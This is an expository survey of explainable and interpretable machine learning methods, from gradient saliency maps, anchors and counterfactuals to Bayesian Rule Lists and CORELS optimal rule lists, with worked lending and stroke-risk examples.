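Developers with access to a neural network's internals can skip much of this sampling. Training already requires a fast way to compute gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as one number in the network changes. The same machinery can compute the gradient with respect to the input:

M(x) = ∂S(x) / ∂x

where S is the score for one class, such as "gazelle". The result has one entry per input number, and for a photograph it can serve as a heat map of the pixels, known as a saliency or sensitivity map. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) is an early example. It produced such maps for image classifiers and then used them as a starting point for outlining the object in the picture.

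If the lender's features could take any value between 0 and 1, the gradient at (1, 1) would be 6 for a and 5 for b. LIME's weights approach these values as σ shrinks, and Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, treat LIME as an approximate gradient method. The two values add up to 11, although the score is only 7, because they are rates of change and not shares of the score.

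A gradient can also miss an important feature entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, though x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

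IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xⱼ dα

In the flat example, this gives x the full credit of 1. For the lender, the gradient for a along the line is 2 + 4α, which averages 4, and the gradient for b is 1 + 4α, which averages 3. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, and here they agree with the Shapley values, but they don't always. For example, if the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

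The baseline should represent the absence of signal. For photographs, the suggested baseline is an all-black image. But the formula multiplies by xⱼ − x′ⱼ, which is zero for a black pixel with this baseline. Black pixels therefore always get zero attribution, even in a picture of a black ball on a white background where the ball determines the class.

Sundararajan and colleagues used their method to find a bug in a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target. The method gave several atoms identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

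Raw gradient maps of photographs tend to be speckled, with stray bright pixels far from the object. SmoothGrad, by Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, reduces the speckle by adding random noise to the image n times and averaging the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than about 50 copies hardly changed the maps. The reason for averaging is that gradients can differ greatly between two images that look the same to a person and that the network classifies correctly, which suggests that much of the speckle is meaningless. But Smilkov and colleagues allow that the network might really rely on scattered pixels, in which case a smoother map would be less faithful. They had no ground truth to measure the maps against and judged them by eye on 200 images, so their results show that SmoothGrad makes the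 maps clearer but not whether it makes them more accurate.

### Anchors

When LIME explained why one neural network classified the sentence "This is not bad" as positive, it gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad". Those weights are reasonable for this sentence, where the two words work together, but a reader might conclude that "not" is a positive sign in general and guess wrongly how the network would classify "This is not good". *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a paper by LIME's inventors, acknowledged that such explanations do not make clear which other inputs they apply to. It proposed if-then rules instead, an idea the inventors developed in 2018 into a method called anchors.

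An anchor is a rule that holds for the input and is enough, on its own, to keep the model's decision the same nearly every time. Two quantities describe it:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A )

coverage(A) = P( z satisfies A )

where z is a random variant of the input. Suppose the lender approves anyone who scores at least 2, and all four kinds of applicant are equally common. For the applicant with a job and a home, the rule "has a job" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%. The rule "owns a home" has a precision of only 50%. The anchor is therefore "has a job". Home ownership does not appear in it, although its Shapley value is 3 out of 7, because the anchor explains the decision and the Shapley values explain the score.

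*MAnchors* (2025), which proposes a faster version, describes the basic search. The search starts with an empty rule and tries adding each available condition in turn. It estimates each candidate rule's precision by running the model on sampled variants. If any candidates reach the precision threshold, usually 95%, the search stops and returns the one with the widest coverage. Otherwise it keeps the most precise candidate and adds another condition. The KL-LUCB algorithm determines how many samples are needed to rank the candidates. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of anchors for text, the default software looks for the shortest rule instead of the widest, because coverage can take a lot of computation and short rules tend to cover more.

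Users have to divide continuous features such as income into ranges before using them in a rule, and the cut-off points may be arbitrary. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, lists this as a limitation of the method and adds that the search may find no suitable rule if the threshold is strict or the model is very complex. The precision also depends on how the variants were made, so a rule that holds for 95% of sentences with randomly replaced words may not hold for 95% of the sentences people write.

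### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the model's decision, which may be all a rejected applicant wants to know. For example, the lender's applicant with a home but no job scores 1 and is rejected. With a job, the same applicant would have scored 7 and been approved.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without forcing companies to reveal their models. They give the example of an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. To find such a statement, they search for an altered input x′ that minimises

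λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the size of the change. They raise λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′, and they repeat the search from several random starting points. The different answers can be useful in themselves, because an applicant may find one change easier to make than another.

Everything depends on d, as their test on law students shows. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year law grades from a student's earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For each student they asked what would have produced an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With ordinary squared distance, the answer was to raise the grade average to 8.4, which is off the scale, and the exam score to 20.6. Grade averages vary far less than exam scores, so a change of a few points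 looked small to the formula when it was in fact enormous. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the feature's typical spread:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median distance of feature k's values from their median. Explanations found with this formula also tend to change only a few features, which keeps them short. For the same student, the answer was now simply to raise the exam score to 34.9.

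The answers for both black students in the example mentioned race. One student was told, in effect, that the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white. A counterfactual like this is evidence that the model treats people differently by race. A counterfactual that omits race doesn't show that the model ignores it, since the white students' answers never mentioned race even though the network used it for everyone.

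The formula doesn't guarantee that the change is possible in real life. It treats the features as independent, so it may suggest changing a patient's insulin level while everything else about the body stays the same. Wachter and colleagues reply that accurate causal models are hard to build and that their simple version is still useful, for example to someone checking whether the lender had the wrong income on file. The paper's title also slightly overstates what the method achieves. The person who receives the explanation never has to see inside the model, but the search in the paper used gradients, so whoever runs it needs access to the model's internals or has to estimate the gradients from many queries.

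### Explaining the whole model

The methods so far explain one prediction at a time. The simplest global method is a surrogate fitted over the whole dataset. A linear surrogate for the lender, fitted to all four kinds of applicant equally, is again −1 + 4a + 3b. With the same cut-off of 2 points, it matches the lender's decision for three of the four kinds but wrongly approves the applicant who has only a home. In their workshop paper, Ribeiro and colleagues argue that global surrogates are often either too complicated to read or too crude to represent the model, which was one of their reasons for making LIME local.

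Partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. To plot it for age, set every patient's age to 30, average the predictions, then repeat for 31 and so on:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σ f(xⱼ = v, other features as in case i)

This is the marginal way of removing every feature except j, and it gives the model the same implausible combinations. The average can also hide differences between groups. For the lender, the average rises by 4 points, from 0.5 without a job to 4.5 with one, but no applicant's score changes by that amount. A job adds 2 points for applicants without a home and 6 for applicants with a home.

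### Assumptions, costs and current use

| Method | What the user has to assume | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | A linear model fits well near the case | One query per variant, typically thousands |
| SHAP | The chosen way of removing features suits the question | Up to 2^M subsets, each averaged over many cases; fewer with sampling |
| Raw gradient | The output is not flat at the input | One gradient |
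| SmoothGrad | Small-scale swings in the gradient are meaningless | About 50 gradients |
| Integrated gradients | The baseline really represents "no signal" | 20–300 gradients, sometimes up to 1,000 |
| Anchors | Random variants resemble real inputs | Many queries for every candidate rule |
| Counterfactual | The distance reflects what counts as a small change | One gradient per search step, over several searches |
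| Global surrogate | A simple model can imitate the black box everywhere | One query per case in the dataset |
| Partial dependence | The feature can vary while the others stay fixed | Cases × plotted values |

The time a query takes varies widely between models. On a laptop in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a prediction by 1,000 decision trees using 5,000 variants of the input, but about ten minutes for a large image network. SHAP needs the most queries when computed exactly. A model with 20 features and 100 background cases would need about 105 million for a single explanation. Some kinds of model allow shortcuts. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, and for ensembles of trees, Lundberg and Lee presented a fast exact method at the 2017 workshop. Gradient methods need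 less computation, but they don't work for trees, whose output stays flat and then jumps.

Günther and colleagues list SHAP, gradient methods, anchors and counterfactuals among the most popular methods for tabular data, and also name LIME among the most prominent. This is a 2025 judgement by specialists, not a count of users, but software gives it some support. The *shapr* package computes both marginal and conditional Shapley values in R and Python, and Alibi's *Anchors*, the documentation of another explanation library, covers text, images and tables. *InstaSHAP* and *MAnchors*, both from 2025, aim mainly to reduce the computation needed for Shapley values and anchors, which suggests that these methods are widely used.

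## How does Bayesian inference help to build and explain models?

When the WHI organisers named Bayesian inference in 2016 as one of two advances that could make readable models competitive, researchers had already used it to search for good rule lists and typical examples. They have also used it to explain black boxes and to measure how uncertain those explanations are.

Bayesian inference multiplies each model's prior probability by the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed outcomes if that model is right. Rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the *posterior*, the probability of each model given the data:

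P(model | data) ∝ P(data | model) × P(model)

A prior can favor short models, but strong enough evidence will override that preference. Suppose a designer chooses a prior that makes a two-rule list 1,000 times as probable as a certain six-rule list. If the data are 50 times as probable under the longer list, the shorter list is still 20 times as probable once the data are taken into account. If the data are 50,000 times as probable under the longer list, the longer list becomes 50 times as probable as the shorter one.

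### Bayesian Rule Lists

*Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) turned this idea into a method for learning rule lists, called Bayesian Rule Lists. First, a data-mining algorithm collects candidates for the "if" part of a rule, such as "diabetes" or "diabetes and heart disease". It keeps every candidate that applies to enough patients and isn't too long. In the paper's stroke study, each candidate had to apply to at least 10% of patients and contain at most two conditions, which left about 2,200 candidates. These limits make the search manageable, but a condition that affects 5% of patients can never have its own rule, however dangerous it is.

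The prior is a recipe for drawing a list at random:

1. Draw the number of rules, m, from a Poisson distribution with mean λ.
2. For each rule, draw the number of conditions, c, from a Poisson distribution with parameter η, leaving out sizes for which no candidates exist.
3. Pick one of the unused candidates of that size, each with equal probability.

The prior probability of a particular list is the product of these steps:

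P(list) = P(m | λ) × Π [ P(cⱼ | η) × 1 / (unused candidates with cⱼ conditions) ]

The user sets λ and η to the list length and rule length that seem reasonable. For predicting strokes, Letham and colleagues chose 3 and 1. The prior favours short lists mainly because of the last step. There are far more possible long lists than short ones, so each long list gets a smaller share of the probability. If 2,000 candidates have two conditions, adding one of them as a fourth rule multiplies the prior by about 3/4 × 1/3 × 1/2,000, or 1/8,000.

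To compute the likelihood, the method assigns each patient to the first rule that applies. Suppose rule j receives nⱼ patients, of whom kⱼ had a stroke. Nobody knows the true risk for this group, so the method averages over all possible risks, treating them as equally probable beforehand. The result is

P(outcomes | list) = Π kⱼ! (nⱼ − kⱼ)! / (nⱼ + 1)!

with one factor for each rule and one for the patients whom no rule covers. The same assumption gives the estimated risk that appears in the list:

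risk = (kⱼ + 1) / (nⱼ + 2)

The uniform prior acts like two extra patients, one with a stroke and one without. If a rule covers 20 patients and 12 of them had a stroke, the estimated stroke risk is therefore 13/22, or 59%. The 95% credible interval, which contains the risk with 95% probability under the model, is wide because the rule covers so few patients. It runs from about 38% to 78%.

These formulas determine when an extra rule is worth adding. Suppose a new rule would split the 20 patients into two groups of ten, one in which everyone had a stroke and one in which only two did. The likelihood would rise by a factor of about 490, which is not enough to offset the longer list's 8,000 times lower prior. With 40 patients in the same proportions, the likelihood would rise by a factor of about 1.2 million, making the longer list much more probable than the shorter one.

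There are about 10²⁰ ordered lists of six rules that can be made from 2,200 candidates, too many to score, so the method samples them. It starts from a random list and repeatedly proposes to move, add or remove one rule. It usually accepts a proposal that raises the posterior, and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, with a smaller chance the bigger the drop. After enough steps, it visits lists roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Unlike a greedy algorithm, the sampler can remove a rule it added earlier. Letham and colleagues ran three samplers from different starting points, discarded the first half of each run, and stopped once the three agreed.

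The output is a large sample of rule lists, but a doctor needs only one. To choose it, Letham and colleagues compute the average list length and average rule length across the sample, then take the most probable list that matches both averages after rounding. They don't simply take the list with the highest posterior probability because the prior gives individual short lists so much weight that this list may be much shorter than most of the sample.

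They tested the method on finished games of tic-tac-toe, where it had to tell whether player X had won. It found all eight ways to win and classified every test game correctly. The greedy tree learners C5.0 and CART were 94% and 90% accurate, although a decision tree can also represent the perfect answer. In this case, at least, the trees fell short because of how the algorithms searched, not because of the form of the model, as must be true for the WHI organisers' argument to hold.

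### The stroke study

Doctors use CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It is a scoring system, a linear model with a few whole-number points that doctors can add up by hand. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or similar event. Its designers chose these factors manually and calibrated the score on 1,733 patients.

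Letham and colleagues drew on insurance claims from 11.1 million people enrolled in Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. They found 12,586 patients with a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and a year of records on either side of it. Of these, 1,786 (14%) had a stroke within the following year. The features were age, sex and 4,146 drugs and medical conditions. Here is one of the resulting lists:

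| Condition | Stroke risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| If paralysed on one side and over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| else if cerebrovascular disorder (an earlier stroke) | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| else if transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| else if blocked or narrowed carotid artery, without infarction | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
| else if altered consciousness and over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
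| else if 70 or younger | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| else | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

The list has six rules, although its expected length under the prior was three, so the data outweighed the preference for brevity. Letham and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time holding back a different fifth of the patients for testing. The five lists were equally long and shared many conditions.

| Model | Mean AUC | Training time (minutes) |
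|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Rule Lists, one list | 0.756 | 21 |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 | none |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a newer clinical score | 0.677 | none |
| CART | 0.704 | 13 |
| C5.0 | 0.704 | 3 |
| Logistic regression with a sparsity penalty | 0.767 | 0.05 |
| Support vector machine | 0.753 | 303 |
| Random forest | 0.774 | 699 |
| Bayesian Rule Lists, averaged over the posterior | 0.775 | 21 |

The single list clearly beat CHADS₂ and came fairly close to the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Unlike the clinical scores, which came from elsewhere, the list had the advantage of learning from the same database that supplied the test patients. That can't fully explain its lead over CHADS₂, since CART and C5.0 had the same advantage and did worse than CHADS₂. The lead was also larger among women, where the list scored 0.747 against 0.717 for CHADS₂, than among men, where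 the scores were 0.738 and 0.730, a difference well within the variation between test groups.

Logistic regression predicted slightly better than the single list and took about three seconds to train, but Letham and colleagues did not count it as interpretable. The study therefore gives good evidence for using rule lists over greedy trees and hand-made scores, but weaker evidence for using them over linear models, which can also be sparse.

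### Rule sets and falling rule lists

A rule deep in a list applies only to patients whom every earlier rule has missed, so a reader cannot interpret it on its own. A rule set avoids this problem because its rules are unordered. It predicts "yes" if any rule applies, for example "approve anyone who has a steady job and no missed payments, or who owns a home". Tong Wang, Rudin and others developed Bayesian rule sets, which use priors that favour few, short rules, much as Letham and colleagues did. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) extends the approach by letting one condition accept several values, such as "lives in Ohio or Texas", so that one rule can replace two.

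Order can also be useful. In the stroke list, the risk rises from 4.6% to 8.7% between the last two lines, so a doctor looking for high-risk patients has to read to the end. Wang and Rudin (2014), in *Falling Rule Lists*, required the risk to fall at every step. Their model starts with the odds for patients whom no rule covers and works upwards, multiplying by a factor of at least 1 for each rule:

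odds of rule l = K × γₗ × γₗ₊₁ × … × γ_L₋₁, with every γ ≥ 1

Here K is the odds at the bottom and L is the number of rules, which are numbered from 0. The prior rules out factors below 1, so every list it allows has the right order. A doctor can stop reading as soon as the risk drops below the level that calls for action.

Wang and Rudin used the method to predict which of about 8,000 patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The risk ranged from 33% at the top of the list, for patients with bed sores who had missed appointments, to 0.9% at the bottom, for the 3,031 patients who matched no rule. The mean AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.82 for logistic regression and 0.79 for a random forest, so the restriction reduced predictive performance little, if at all.

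Falling rule lists fell further behind on four other public datasets, where they trailed the best method by 0.03 to 0.06 in AUC. On spam email, the list scored 0.91 and the best method 0.97, so the list ranked about three times as many pairs of emails wrongly. *Falling Rule Lists* describes its results as "not often substantially worse" than those of other methods, which seems generous for the spam data.

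Letham and colleagues mention other work that applied both kinds of list to the clock drawing test, in which doctors screen for disorders such as Alzheimer's by asking patients to draw a clock. The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* also contain a paper on interpretable models for this test.

### Prototypes and key features

People often reason from examples instead of rules. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) uses examples to explain clusters, which are groups of similar cases that an algorithm finds without labels. Each cluster has a *prototype*, a real case from the data that represents it best, and a *subspace*, the set of features that matter for that cluster. In a collection of recipes, for example, the model found a chili cluster whose prototype was "Generic Chili Recipe" and whose key features were beer, chili powder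 and tomato.

The model assumes that cases in a cluster tend to copy the prototype on the key features and vary freely on the rest. For each possible value v of a feature, it sets a weight

g(v) = λ (1 + c), if the feature is key and v is the prototype's value

g(v) = λ, otherwise

A larger weight makes a value more common in the cluster. With λ = 1 and c = 50, as in one of the paper's examples, a key feature with three possible values would take the prototype's value about 96% of the time on average (51/53). A feature that isn't key would take each value a third of the time. Different features of a single case can come from different clusters. The method samples clusters, prototypes and key features together, so each choice can influence the others.

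Kim and her co-authors tested the prototypes on 24 people. Each person saw the ingredients of 16 recipes and assigned each recipe to one of four to six clusters. For half the recipes, they saw the ingredients of each cluster's prototype. For the other half, they saw a list of each cluster's most important ingredients from latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard clustering model that describes each cluster by probabilities. They assigned 85.9% of recipes correctly with the prototypes and 71.3% with the lists.

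This is a substantial difference, and participants did not take noticeably longer with prototypes. But they did not significantly prefer either format, so they seem not to have noticed that prototypes helped them. Asking people which explanation they like would have missed the benefit. The study left out the key features, so it supports only half of the method. It also measured how well people understood clusters, not predictions. To use the model as a classifier, Kim and her co-authors fed each case's mixture of clusters into a support vector machine, which needs its own explanation.

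### Uncertainty in LIME and SHAP

Because LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on random samples, two runs can give different weights for the same prediction. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed Bayesian versions, called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, that report how far to trust each weight. They treat the black box's output on a variant z as a linear surrogate plus an error:

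f(z) = φ · z + ε, with ε ~ Normal(0, σ² / πₓ(z))

Here φ contains the weights of the explanation, and πₓ(z) is the proximity weight from LIME or SHAP. Variants far from the original have a larger error variance, so they count for less. With priors on φ and σ², the posterior has a closed form and does not require the long sampling that rule lists need. Its mean matches the ordinary LIME or SHAP weights if the proximity weights are the same. The Bayesian version adds a credible interval around each weight and an estimate of how badly the surrogate fits.

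Slack and colleagues use a prediction from the COMPAS data on rearrest to show why this is useful. With 100 variants, the intervals overlapped too much to tell which feature mattered most. With 2,000, the feature "Female" clearly came first. Ordinary LIME gave contradictory rankings in the two cases, with no warning that the ranking from 100 variants was unreliable.

The method can also estimate how many more queries it needs. After S initial variants, the number still to run is

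G = 4s² / [ π̄ · (W / q)² ] − S

where s² measures the surrogate's error so far, π̄ is the average proximity weight, W is the interval width the user wants, and q is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Halving the width takes four times as many queries in total. Slack and colleagues also save queries by choosing variants on which the surrogate is most uncertain, which made the process up to twice as fast. Their explanations were 53% more stable on average than those of LIME and SHAP.

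An explanation can have narrow intervals and still be unfaithful to the model. In the earlier lending example, where the score is 2a + b + 4ab, enough queries would fix the equally weighted LIME surrogate at −1 + 4a + 3b with almost no uncertainty, yet it would be wrong by one point for every kind of applicant. BayesLIME's error estimate would reveal this misfit, but the intervals around the weights 4 and 3 would not. The intervals also do not account for the user's choice of neighbourhood, which can change the weights much more than random sampling does.

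### From 744 regions to four rules

Other researchers have used probability models to approximate a large ensemble of trees with a few rules. An ensemble divides the possible inputs into regions, often more than a thousand, and predicts one value in each. At the first WHI workshop, Hara and Hayashi (2016), in *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable*, proposed keeping the ensemble for predictions and fitting a second model with only a few regions to explain it.

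Boundaries between regions are hard to optimise directly, so Hara and Hayashi list all the yes-or-no questions in the trees and describe each new region by the probability of a "yes" to each question. A probability of 1 or 0 becomes a condition in a rule, and anything in between means the question doesn't matter in that region. An algorithm then alternates between assigning cases to regions and adjusting the regions, to bring the small model's outputs as close as possible to the ensemble's.

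On artificial data, the simplified model used four regions instead of 744 and recovered the true pattern, with a test error of 0.02 compared with the ensemble's 0.01. On data about the heating needs of buildings, the four rules were easy to read, but the error rose from 0.22 to 20.19. The rules show that one group of buildings needs much more heating than the rest, but they lose most of the ensemble's precision.

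Hara and Hayashi report that an ordinary decision tree did far worse on the heating data, with 37 rules and an error of 168.19. This comparison looks unreliable. The tree's printed rules split "relative compactness" at 624.75, while the four extracted rules split it at 0.75, which suggests somebody mixed up the columns.

The workshop method is probabilistic but not fully Bayesian, and the user has to choose the number of rules. Hara and Hayashi's longer paper with the same main title, *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable* (2016), uses Bayesian model selection so that the algorithm can choose this number.

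### Weight of evidence

Bayes' rule can itself provide the form of an explanation. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, start from research on how people explain things to each other. People usually explain why one thing happened and not another, and they do it in a few simple steps. A quantity called weight of evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good popularised from 1950, fits this pattern. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, it is

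woe(h : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

Bayes' rule then becomes a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + weight of evidence

Suppose one in five patients at a clinic has flu, so the prior odds are 1:4. A symptom is eight times as likely in patients with flu as in the others. For a patient with the symptom, the posterior odds are 8:4, or 2:1, a probability of 67%. In base-2 logarithms, the same update is the sum −2 + 3 = 1.

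Keeping the two terms apart guards against the well-known tendency to neglect the base rate. Someone who neglected it here might mistake the ratio of 8 for odds of 8:1 and conclude that the patient has an 89% chance of flu. Many explanation methods don't display the base rate.

With several pieces of evidence, the weights add up, much like the terms of the pneumonia model:

woe(h : e₁, …, eₙ) = Σ log [ P(eᵢ | e₁, …, eᵢ₋₁, h) / P(eᵢ | e₁, …, eᵢ₋₁, not h) ]

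Each weight depends on the evidence that came before it. If nearly everyone with a fever also has chills, whichever symptom comes second will add little. The order changes the individual weights but not their total. Shapley values deal with a similar problem by averaging over all orders.

When there are many possible answers, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues rule them out in stages. An explanation of a diagnosis might first show why the disease is viral rather than bacterial, then why it is this virus and not another. They also group related features, since nobody can use thousands of separate weights. The method requires estimates of how likely each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis, which many classifiers don't supply. They report that the method can estimate the weights accurately from limited samples. They also interviewed ten practitioners about using the tool.

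### Objections to Bayesian readable models

Sampling takes time, but not always more than the alternatives. The stroke lists took 21 minutes, which is slow compared with logistic regression but over 30 times faster than the random forest in the same study. More fundamentally, a sampler cannot prove that it has found the best list, which exact search methods aim to do. Even if three samplers agree, they may all have missed a better list.

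In *A decision-theoretic approach for model interpretability in Bayesian framework*, Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues (2020) object to using the prior to express a preference for readable models. A prior should describe what people believe about the process that produced the data, and a doctor's preference for a short list is not evidence about what causes strokes. If a prior mixes beliefs with preferences, they argue, there is no reason to expect a good trade-off between accuracy and readability. A prior that favors readability is also hard to write for a neural network.

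One proposal is to fit the most accurate Bayesian model possible, ignoring readability, and then find a simple model that imitates its predictions, with a penalty for complexity. The accurate model smooths out noise that a simple model might otherwise fit. In tests on seven datasets, with 50 runs each, small decision trees built this way were more accurate than trees fitted directly to the data at every size, with one exception. The difference was not significant for the smallest trees.

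This experiment doesn't test the objection very well, because the trees that represented the "interpretability prior" came from CART, a greedy algorithm, rather than a method such as Bayesian Rule Lists. The results show that imitating a good model can beat greedy fitting, but not whether it beats a careful search with a prior.

The objection matters more to someone who reads the posterior as a statement of what is probably true than to someone who only wants one good list. In the latter case, the prior works like the penalty in Rudin's formula, and nobody has to believe it. The intervals in the stroke list also need careful reading, because they do not account for uncertainty about whether the list is the right one.

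Averaging over the posterior would take that doubt into account, and it raised the AUC in the stroke study from 0.756 to 0.775. But Letham and colleagues accept that the average of thousands of lists is "no longer interpretable". They suggest predicting with the average and showing users a few lists from the sample as example explanations. The lists would then be post-hoc explanations, which may disagree with the prediction they are supposed to explain.

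Prototypes raise a similar problem. *Bayesian Patchworks* (2018), which develops the Bayesian Case Model for predicting health outcomes, points out that the prototypes change during sampling. "Prototype 3" may be a different patient from one sample to the next, so its average weight has no clear meaning.

*Bayes Point Rule Set Learning* (2022) tries to avoid this problem by finding one rule set that approximates the best possible average. Its conclusion reports that the rules are accurate and readable, but the method could not yet handle continuous features, such as blood pressure, or more than two classes.

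### Work in 2026

Some recent work on readable rules no longer uses sampling. Chen and Rudin (2017), in *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists*, had already recast falling rule lists as an optimisation problem, though they acknowledged that the Bayesian version allows averaging. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, learn rule sets by submodular maximisation, a technique for problems in which each further rule adds less than the one before. Even a simple algorithm for such problems can have a guarantee, in this case on how many cases the rules cover. They report average coverage more than 2.5 times that of the next best method, and higher accuracy.

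Bayesian methods may also be useful alongside large language models, which nobody can replace with a rule list. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes using a language model to read documents and a Bayesian network to do the reasoning. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities for how they depend on one another. For a welfare benefits claim, the language model would extract facts about employment, income and residence. The network would check whether these facts are consistent, send the language model back to the documents if they aren't, and calculate the probability that the person is eligible. An applicant could then challenge a particular fact or link in the network.

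This architecture is an untested proposal. Its weakest point is translating language into the network's variables, which Leonelli acknowledges is the most uncertain part of the design. If the language model misreads an income but the wrong figure is consistent with everything else, the network's reasoning will be transparent but based on a false premise.

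## How does large-scale optimisation find small, accurate models?

The sampler behind Bayesian Rule Lists can find a good model but cannot prove that no better one exists. Researchers who use large-scale optimisation, the other advance that the WHI organisers named in 2016, try to supply that proof. They have worked on rule lists, rule sets, scoring systems and decision trees. In each case the task is, roughly, to search a family of models for the one that minimises

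training error + λ × size

Training error is the share of training cases the model gets wrong. Size is the number of rules in a list, leaves in a tree or features in a scoring system. Minimising training error with a penalty on size follows Rudin's recipe, with sparsity as the measure of interpretability.

The number λ is the extra error a designer will accept to make the model one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to lower the error by more than one percentage point to be worth including, so on 10,000 patients it must correct more than 100 predictions. A ten-rule list with 20% error ties with a four-rule list with 26% error, because both score 0.30.

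### Why greedy methods can miss the best model

With 1,000 candidate conditions and at most ten rules, there are about 10³⁰ possible rule lists. A computer that scored a billion of them per second would need about 30 trillion years to score them all. Finding the best decision tree is no easier. The problem is NP-hard, which means that in the worst cases, the running time of every known algorithm explodes as the problem grows.

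Greedy methods such as CART avoid the explosion in the number of possible trees by choosing one question at a time. Suppose patients react badly to a drug exactly when they carry one of two genetic markers but not both. Half of all patients carry each marker, independently of the other. A blood test agrees with the outcome 60% of the time, whatever markers the patient has. Neither marker alone helps predict the reaction, so CART starts with the blood test. If the tree is limited to two questions in a row, CART can then add only one marker, which doesn't help, and the error stays at 40%. A tree that uses one marker and then the other makes no errors.

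*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) reports that greedy trees can be larger than necessary by any factor, and that provably optimal trees balance size and accuracy better on average.

### CORELS: branch and bound over rule lists

CORELS (Certifiably Optimal RulE ListS) finds the best rule list that can be built from a given set of conditions. The problem is intractable in the worst case, but Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) show in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* that on real data an algorithm can eliminate most lists without evaluating them.

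The technique is branch and bound. CORELS starts from an empty list and extends it one rule at a time. For every opening, meaning the first few rules of a list, it computes

bound = share of all cases the opening gets wrong + λ × number of rules in the opening

Later rules apply only to cases that the opening does not cover, so they cannot undo its mistakes and can only add more mistakes and length. Therefore, no list that begins with this opening can score below the bound.

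If λ = 0.01 and the best list so far has three rules and 33% error, its objective is 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. Suppose CORELS then reaches four opening rules that already misclassify 33% of all cases. Any list that begins with those rules has an objective of at least 0.33 + 0.04 = 0.37, so CORELS discards all such lists. With 1,000 conditions, this removes almost a million six-rule lists in one step.

CORELS can also look one rule ahead. An opening of four rules that gets 31.5% of cases wrong has a bound of 0.355, so the four-rule list might still be the best. But a fifth rule would raise the bound to 0.365, so CORELS doesn't need to try any extension.

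Angelino and colleagues derive other limits from the same objective:

- Every rule in the best list must classify at least a share λ of the cases correctly, or deleting it would improve the score.
- The best list has at most 1/(2λ) rules, or 50 if λ is 0.01. Always guessing the commoner outcome scores 0.5 or less, and a longer list would pay more than that in penalties alone.
- If some cases look identical but have different outcomes, every list must get the minority among them wrong. CORELS adds these unavoidable errors to the bound.

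The first limit lets CORELS ignore rare conditions safely, whereas the 10% cut-off in the stroke study was a matter of judgement. With λ = 0.01, a condition that applies to fewer than 1% of patients cannot appear in the list that scores best on the objective. A doctor who wanted a rule for such a condition would have to change the objective.

CORELS has to compute millions of bounds, so each one must be quick to compute. It stores every condition as a bit vector, a string with a 1 for each case that meets the condition and a 0 for each that doesn't. Suppose there are eight cases, and 11101100 marks those that the opening rules have not yet caught. A new condition has the vector 10111010. Combining the two with "and" gives 10101000, so the new rule catches three cases. If the outcomes are 10001011, another "and" gives 10001000. Two of the three are "yes", so the rule should predict "yes" and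 will make one mistake. Processors can perform these "and" operations on dozens of cases at once.

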